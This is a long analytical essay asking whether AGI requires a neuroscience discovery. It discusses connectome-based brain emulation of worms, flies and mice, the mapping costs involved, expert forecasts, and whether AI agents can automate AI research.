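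In a 2021 paper, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best models predicted nearly all the variation that any model could have explained in some of the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites this as a surprising result but notes that researchers still dispute how to interpret such tests.

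In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers divide the scans at random, many test scans come from just before or after a scan used to choose the weights. With the scans divided this way, a trivial model based only on how close together they were predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Language models may still resemble the brain, but the early scores made the evidence for this look much stronger than it was.

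Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues suggest that neural networks and brains may represent similar content but learn it by fundamentally different mechanisms. They compared the error signals of backpropagation with human brain activity and found that the signals' order and location did not match what a biologically plausible version of backpropagation would produce.

Comparing trained networks with brains gives little support to the claim that artificial general intelligence requires a fundamental discovery about the brain. Where the networks resemble brains, engineers have reached the brain's solution without first having to discover it in the brain. Other networks perform as well as brains despite differing from them, so the brain's solution isn't the only one. Neuroscience could still be necessary for abilities that no network has yet acquired, but we can't determine whether it is by comparing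 brains with existing networks.

### Predicting the next advance

The history is a poor guide to those abilities, partly because it contains so few cases. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials and we know nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Backpropagation, the transformer and scaling all came without a discovery about the brain. With no successes in three trials, the rule gives neuroscience a 20% chance of supplying the next big advance. The estimate nearly doubles, to 37.5%, if we also count the artificial neuron and convolutional networks as successes and TD learning as a failure, so it depends heavily on which advances we include.

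The rule also assumes that the next problem will be like the earlier ones. Engineers tend to solve the problems that best suit their methods first, so the remaining problems may be the ones for which they most need help. Learning from little data and retaining new skills could be among them. But researchers inspired by the brain have worked on both for decades, and the best recent results on retaining skills came from changing how language models are trained.

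The influence of neuroscience on AI doesn't show that AI needed it. Hubel and Wiesel's work influenced Fukushima, but we can't tell whether machine vision needed that work without knowing what engineers would have built otherwise. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the closest thing to a natural experiment. The brain had been using something like it for millions of years, yet people discovered it by working on machines before they found it in the brain.

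## Could a brain be copied without anyone understanding it?

A machine could use the brain's methods even if nobody ever worked out what those methods were. In whole brain emulation, technicians would measure the structure of a particular brain and run a detailed simulation of it. If the brain came from an adult and the copy worked, it would be AGI. The argument that such a copy is possible in principle doesn't explain how to make one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a practical route after holding a workshop in Oxford the year before. It has roughly five steps:

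1. Preserve the brain with chemicals or by freezing it, so that its fine structure stays in place.
2. Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope.
3. Trace every neuron from slice to slice and mark its synapses, which produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.
4. Give each neuron and synapse in the map a behaviour, based on its type and on experiments with living cells.
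5. Run the result on a computer, connect it to a real or simulated body, and compare it with the original.

Copying a brain doesn't require knowing why the brain as a whole is intelligent, but it does require knowing which of its features matter. Similarly, a monk who can't read Greek can copy a Greek manuscript, as long as he knows to reproduce the shapes of the letters but not the colour of the ink.

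### Which details matter?

The philosophy blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009) summarises three assumptions behind the roadmap. Simulating the brain at some intermediate level of detail must be enough to reproduce its higher-level abilities. People must understand the parts at that level well enough to model them, and some computer must be able to run the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail for simulating a brain, from large brain modules down to quantum physics. At one middle level, the program tracks only when each neuron fires and how strong each synapse is. The next level adds the voltages in different parts of a neuron, and the one after that adds chemical concentrations. Most people at the workshop guessed that one of these three would be enough, although the third would need an estimated ten million times as much computing power as the first.

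Nobody has settled the question since. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that they don't know whether an emulation needs particular proteins, non-neuronal cells called glia, or neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. They think only experiments can answer this.

They also distinguish an emulation, which produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. An LLM trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. AGI doesn't have to be an emulation, but anyone who copies a brain without understanding it has to rely on the internal causes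 being right, because they have no other reason to expect the copy to cope with untested situations.

AGI needs to be able to learn, and a copy with fixed synapses would resemble a person who can't form lasting memories. Step 4 therefore has to include the rule by which synapses change, which is one of the candidates for the missing principle. The people making the copy would need to know this rule, but they wouldn't need to explain why following it leads to intelligence. So emulation could produce AGI without a theory of intelligence, but perhaps not without a discovery about how brains learn.

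### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They combined sections from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

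OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. Signals pass from its nervous system to its body but not back, so the worm can't react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes feedback from the surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its designers adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the activity of the whole network resembled recordings from real worms, rather than reading them from the wiring diagram. No simulation yet reproduces the whole range of a real worm's behaviour, which also includes searching for food in stages, seeking out a preferred temperature and learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

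One reason is that the wiring diagram shows only some of the ways neurons affect each other. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light while recording from the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides.

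Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict worms' neural activity without using the wiring. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough for emulation, but it is weaker evidence that emulation is hopeless than people sometimes suggest. Although forty years is a long time to spend on 302 neurons, for most of that time nobody could make the other measurements needed. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and they still haven't recorded nearly all of a worm's neurons at once. Few people have worked on the problem either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide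 work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. Each neuron *i* has a voltage *v*ᵢ, which changes according to

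d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ.

The voltage drifts back towards its resting value *v*₀ at a speed set by τ, while input from other neurons, *g*ᵢ, pushes it up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. When neuron *j* fires, it changes *g*ᵢ by

*W* · *s*ⱼ · *n*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. This change fades within milliseconds. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same τ, and *W* is the same for every synapse in the brain.

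*W* was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to tastes, or would start or prevent feeding and grooming, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. The predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. The model also led the team to discover that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

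That is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model predicted that a neuron would have no effect. The tests also focused on feeding and antenna cleaning, which are fairly direct responses to taste or touch. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that wiring determines much of what a fly's neurons do, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. A method that works for a fly's feeding reflex may therefore work less well for things a person has learned, such as French.

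Another model from 2024 shows how to fill in what a connectome leaves out. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system. They didn't know the strengths of the synapses or the electrical properties of the cells, so they found suitable values by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in film clips. Many of the artificial neurons then responded to the same things as their counterparts in real flies. The results depended heavily on using the correct wiring, but the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. That knowledge made up for some of the missing measurements, and nobody could name the task as precisely for most of the human cortex.

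### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced what it called the first whole-brain emulation to control a body and produce several behaviours. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from Shiu's 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

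Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the connection works. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as touching food into input for the matching sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons, which control turning, forward speed and the extension of the mouthparts. FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs. So the brain model can set the fly's speed and direction, but other software has to turn these commands into steps, and the simulated fly is less complete than it looks in the video.

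The next map did include the nerve cord. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons, and its release led many people to connect the virtual fly to video games such as *Doom*. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, a flexible network trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior. Mineault enjoyed the stunts but concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

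A simple test would be to shuffle the connections at random and retrain the system. If it plays just as well, the fly's specific wiring did not help. Lappalainen's model did worse without the right wiring, so it is better evidence than the games that copying a connectome can reproduce some of what a brain does.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The sample contains around 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so researchers can compare this activity with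 the cells' connections.

Researchers can't observe individual neurons at work throughout a living mammal's brain, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. This limit doesn't apply to a dead brain, which technicians can slice and examine for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will have to infer what most mammalian neurons do from their structure and chemistry, after learning how to do so in worms, fish and flies.

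The map itself is mostly a matter of money. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio, a project his organisation launched, and others in the field hope to bring the total down to between $10 million and $30 million. He takes a human brain to be about 1,000 times bigger than a mouse's, which gives these totals:

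| | Mouse connectome | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | $7 billion to $21 billion | $7 trillion to $21 trillion |
| Marblestone's target | $10 million to $30 million | $10 billion to $30 billion |

Correcting errors accounts for over 95% of the 2023 estimate, so meeting the target depends mainly on needing fewer people for this work. E11 Bio makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which serve as barcodes that let software match two pieces of the same cell across a gap. In one test, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

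Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, down from about $16,500 for the worm. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, so reaching the target means cutting the cost by a further factor of 230 to 700. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. If costs rise with volume rather than neuron count, the lower human estimate becomes roughly $30 billion to $80 billion.

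Even then, the money would buy only a map, which wouldn't show how each cell behaves or the rule by which synapses change. Marblestone isn't sure anyone needs to map every neuron in a human brain. He would rather map a whole mouse brain, the human regions that produce innate reactions and rewards, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, which together would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. These maps would be useless for copying a person, so making them only makes sense if they can reveal a principle of how brains work.

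### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and their simulation was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The copy worked because the map was complete and engineers knew what a single transistor does.

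Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study brains. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, which the games use differently, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

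The other methods were also misleading. Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were only a by-product of the computation. However, one method, which looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

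The chip should have been an easy case, with one type of transistor, no noise and no limit on what the researchers could measure. But they recorded only the start of each game, and they acknowledge that they might have learned more from simpler programs that each used a single operation. Their results show that complete data and standard methods are not enough, though they don't rule out that another analysis could have worked. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to understand a brain from its connectome alone.

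### Looking for the training procedure

*Donkey Kong* was stored in the cartridge, so nobody could have found it in the chip's wiring. Marblestone thinks neuroscientists make a similar mistake when they try to decode everything a brain has learned. He told Patel that he doesn't need to know how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge, since any such circuit will be a very complicated learned pattern. He wants to describe the brain as engineers describe an LLM, by its architecture, its learning rule, its starting state and the functions it trains on. Marblestone credits this idea partly to Kording, who argued in a later paper with Timothy Lillicrap that people may never be able to summarise what a trained network does, but can still describe how it learned to do it.

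Patel objected that we know these things about LLMs only because people chose them, not because anyone worked them out from the parameters, and that a connectome is more like a list of parameters. Marblestone answered that researchers already have several theories of how the brain learns, and that a connectome would provide a huge number of facts for testing them. For example, it could show how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas. Researchers now have to design a separate experiment for each of these questions.

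A map of a small piece of mouse cortex has already helped to test a learning rule. Sometimes one neuron forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had nearly the same history of activity, so if that activity had strengthened them as far as it could, they should be large and about equal in size. In 2019 Alessandro Motta and colleagues looked for such pairs in a block less than a tenth of a millimetre across. They used the sizes of the synapses to work out an upper limit on how much of the circuit this kind of learning could have shaped, without having to decode what any of the neurons represented.

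But Motta's team had a rule in mind before they looked at the map. Jonas and Kording accept that the right account of a brain would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it. A connectome is therefore most useful for choosing between ideas that people already have. It also shows the brain at only one moment, and many learning rules could have produced the same arrangement of synapses.

A working emulation would be much more informative than a map. Experimenters could change one rule at a time, run the same brain again and see whether it still learned. They might well discover the principle this way, but they would be studying a machine that already had general intelligence, much as Carnot studied steam engines that already worked.

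## If a discovery is needed, how soon might it come, and from whom?

Most of the best-known AI researchers who expect another discovery think it will come from machine learning, and some have started companies to look for it. Few of the AI researchers who expect a discovery are waiting for a brain map detailed enough to learn from, which could take many years to make.

### What AI researchers expect

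In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% of respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not just LLMs.

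This is weaker evidence for a missing discovery than it sounds. Someone who makes the engineering claim, expecting AGI to come from ten more years of steady improvement in training methods, could also doubt that scaling current approaches will be enough. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI in AAAI (2025), so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. They answered before models improved so much on ARC-AGI-2.

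Of the respondents who answered about embodied AI, 80% agreed that it helps to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Their answers don't show whether they think this is necessary, or how many would have agreed about neuroscience alone.

Individuals' remarks are also easy to overinterpret. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, by Dubach, quotes Sam Altman telling a room of students in March 2026 that he would bet on finding a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", which were the leading language networks before the transformer. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the remark as a retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman was answering a question about which undervalued area of research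 might suddenly take off, and he didn't say that AGI depended on a new architecture. If the transformer was an improvement rather than a discovery, another gain of the same size would fit the engineering claim.

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those they trained on. He thinks the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and he wants AI systems that combine several methods. According to R&D World, his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and does nothing else. It shows how good a specialised system can be, but not how to combine specialised parts into a general intelligence. Marcus also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

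| Person | Stated view | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Known methods are probably enough | Engineering |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI was "70 to 80% there" even before Astra | Engineering |
| Sam Altman | Another gain as big as the transformer is there to find | Engineering, unless AGI depends on that gain |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs | New idea, tentatively |
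| Ilya Sutskever | After years of scaling, AI is "back to the age of research" | New idea |
| Yann LeCun | Scaling LLMs alone will not reach human-level AI | New idea, from machine learning |
| Gary Marcus | AI needs to combine different methods | New idea, from cognitive science and older AI |
| Adam Marblestone | Brains probably use methods that AI lacks | Brain principle, as a hunch |

Only Marblestone looks mainly to neuroscience, and he doesn't insist that AGI requires it. Even Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, doesn't say the remaining breakthroughs must come from that field. Nearly everyone in the table runs a company, raises money for research or has defended the same position for years, so their statements are better evidence of what they believe than of who is right.

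### Nine more years?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if LLMs can't become AGI. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, 16 and 9 years before he wrote. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He therefore expects to wait about 9 years for another advance as big as the transformer and about 16 for one as big as deep learning.

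The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that the gap between two advances lasts *T* years, and that we are at a random point in it, with *a* years gone. The fraction that has gone, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. We will wait more than *t* years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of this is

P(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

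The chance that the next advance has still not come after *t* years is one half when *t* equals *a*, which gives Alexander's figures of nine years for an advance the size of the transformer and sixteen for one the size of deep learning. The chance is three quarters when *t* is a third of *a*, so there is a 25% chance that the advance will come within three years in the first case and within about five in the second.

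| Chance that the advance has come | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the first two rows, but the others follow from the same rule. Very long waits are so likely that the average wait is infinite. The rule therefore doesn't support confidence that AGI is either remote or close.

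The figures depend heavily on which earlier advance we use for comparison. If AGI needs only something as big as the training that enabled LLMs to reason at length, which Alexander dates to 2024, the rule gives even odds within two years. If it needs something as big as the first neural networks of the 1950s, the rule gives even odds within about seventy years. Deutsch thinks that AGI requires one of the best ideas ever, so he would probably choose the longer estimate.

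We can also try the rule on the past. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the rule's middle estimate for the next advance would have been 1985, which was 25 years too early. The middle estimate can therefore be wrong by decades, though this case doesn't refute the rule, which would have given a 21% chance of waiting that long.

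Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He answers that the number of researchers usually grows fast enough to compensate, and that the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists have found that steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips requires ever more research. So his answer is reasonable as long as the growth in researchers continues.

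A bigger problem is that the rule estimates when *some* advance of a given size will arrive. AGI may need a particular one, such as a way to turn quick learning into lasting skill, and the next big advance could be about something else. AGI may also need more than one. The rule doesn't work for two advances in a row, because *a* is zero just after the first, which makes the predicted wait for the second zero. Suppose instead that advances arrive at random, once every nine years on average. The chance of at least one advance then reaches 25% after 2.6 years, but the chance of at least two takes almost nine years to reach 25%.

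Developers would also need time to use the new idea. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power they now have. He also expects companies to have several proposals ready if LLMs ever stop improving, so they would lose only a few months. The delay would be that short only if one of the proposals were right, and researchers have long worked on data efficiency without matching a child's.

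Alexander's 25% is therefore probably too high for the specific discovery that AGI might need. But his main point holds even if the chance is only 10% within five years. It would still be a mistake to conclude that AGI is a long way off just because it needs a new idea.

### Laboratories looking for something else

Flapping Airplanes announced in January 2026 that it had raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The Decoder reported that the company is considering new loss functions, and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, to help models learn from less data. In TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, the founders described their approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it.

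The company's name refers to early attempts at flight. According to NeuronFeed, the flapping wing represents today's scaling, and the company hopes to find the better design. But inventors built flapping wings because birds flap theirs, so the comparison is at least as good an argument against copying the brain. In July 2026 the company was still keeping its research directions secret, and it doesn't appear to have published any results.

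Tworek's company, Core Automation, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for its work on data efficiency and continual learning. Tworek said he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there. That fits Alexander's view that leading companies won't risk much on new methods while LLMs keep improving. So a small company might find the idea first, and a larger one might then copy it.

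LeCun's AMI Labs is developing the approach behind Meta's V-JEPA 2, so it starts from a published method. Transformer points out that LLMs may reach AGI before any of these alternatives is ready. In that case, AGI would not have required the alternatives, even if they turned out to be better.

So far the investments show only that experienced people think an important discovery is possible. Investors can profit from a method that makes training cheaper even if AGI would have arrived without it.

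### Could AI make the discovery?

AI companies also hope that their own models will find the next idea. On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set this goal, wrote the definition and graded the result itself. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

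In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work people hand over and doesn't mean the agents could replace three researchers. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). People still set research priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

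Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model outperformed the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers were also adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

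If AI improves AI research, the improved research should produce better AI, which should improve research again. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their condition is

*r* × *p* × *c* > 1,

where *r* is how much algorithms improve in response to more research, *p* the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point of ability, and *c* the number of points gained from better algorithms. They estimate *r* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *p* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point makes research 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, and 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly one more point.

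Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value of *p* from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of such tools was close to zero. That makes *p* (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, so each point currently leads to a little more than half of another. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but it also seems to be growing. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but might become so.

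Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce the missing discovery. The same paper suggests that agents could become very good at raising benchmark scores while remaining poor at making major breakthroughs, including finding a method that lets models learn efficiently in new surroundings. But an agent trying only to raise a score might still find such a method by accident.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of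 model access and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their statistics, although most of the team's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small, inconclusive experiments, and settled for weak negative results. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. They left over half of their budget for using the model unspent.

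Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but the team hadn't yet tested Opus 5 or Astra. Still, the agents' tendency to give up quickly matters for this kind of discovery. Neural networks disappointed most researchers for decades before they worked well, and an agent that gives up on its best idea within hours would probably have given up on them too.

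Agents may have a better chance with data efficiency because it is easy to score, as the BabyLM Challenge shows. But Cunningham and colleagues note that many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly in very large models. A method that does best in a small, inexpensive test may lose its advantage in a large model, and a better method may show no benefit until someone funds a larger test.

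### If someone finds the brain's algorithm

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes asked what would happen after someone discovered how the brain learns. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm that people can understand and that differs fundamentally from deep learning. On those assumptions, he gave a more than 25% chance that AGI would arrive less than ten years after the discovery and that training it would cost under $10 million.

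The low cost follows from the estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. One H100 chip running at full speed would take about 280,000 hours (10⁹ seconds) to do as many. Renting the chip for that long at $2 to $3 an hour would cost less than $1 million, though chips rarely run at full speed.

Byrnes thinks the real figure could be lower still, because running an algorithm directly takes much less work than simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, some circuits of about thirty neurons produce a steady rhythm. A program could simulate all thirty and their connections, or it could calculate

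*y* = sin(ω*t* + φ)

in a single line.

Training might still take a long time if the algorithm has to learn from one experience after another. Byrnes estimated how long from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the computer game *StarCraft II*. Its training took 10²³ operations over 14 days, so ten times as many would take 140 days if the new algorithm could divide its work among chips equally well. Engineers would also need time to turn a rough program into a reliable large-scale system. For deep learning, that took about seven years, from a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed it would take three to six years for a new algorithm, because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over.

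Because the hardware already exists, progress could be abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes revisits an old scenario in which a small team's system goes very quickly from unimpressive to far more intelligent than people. LLMs have instead improved over several years as companies built larger data centres, which gave outsiders some warning.

Cotra considered a similar estimate in her 2020 report and gave it a weight of only 5%. She argued that if AGI were that cheap to train, some rich company would probably have done it already. Byrnes replied that no company could run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Cotra also expected machines to need about a thousand times as much computation as a brain, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thought this counted the inefficiency twice, since the estimate of 10²⁴ already expresses the brain's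 work in computer operations.

Even if Cotra was right about the factor of a thousand, the hardware exists. Training would take 10²⁷ operations, which the 100,000 chips at Colossus could perform in about four months at full speed. Renting that much computing would cost over $500 million, so although a small team might discover the algorithm, it would need a large company or investors to pay for training AGI.

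The more important objection is to Byrnes's starting assumptions, which he said he didn't fully believe. His answers to Cotra work only if the brain's advantage comes from one algorithm that people can understand. If it comes from thousands of separate adjustments, researchers will have to find them a few at a time. Each would make AI slightly better, so progress would be gradual even if all of them came from the brain.
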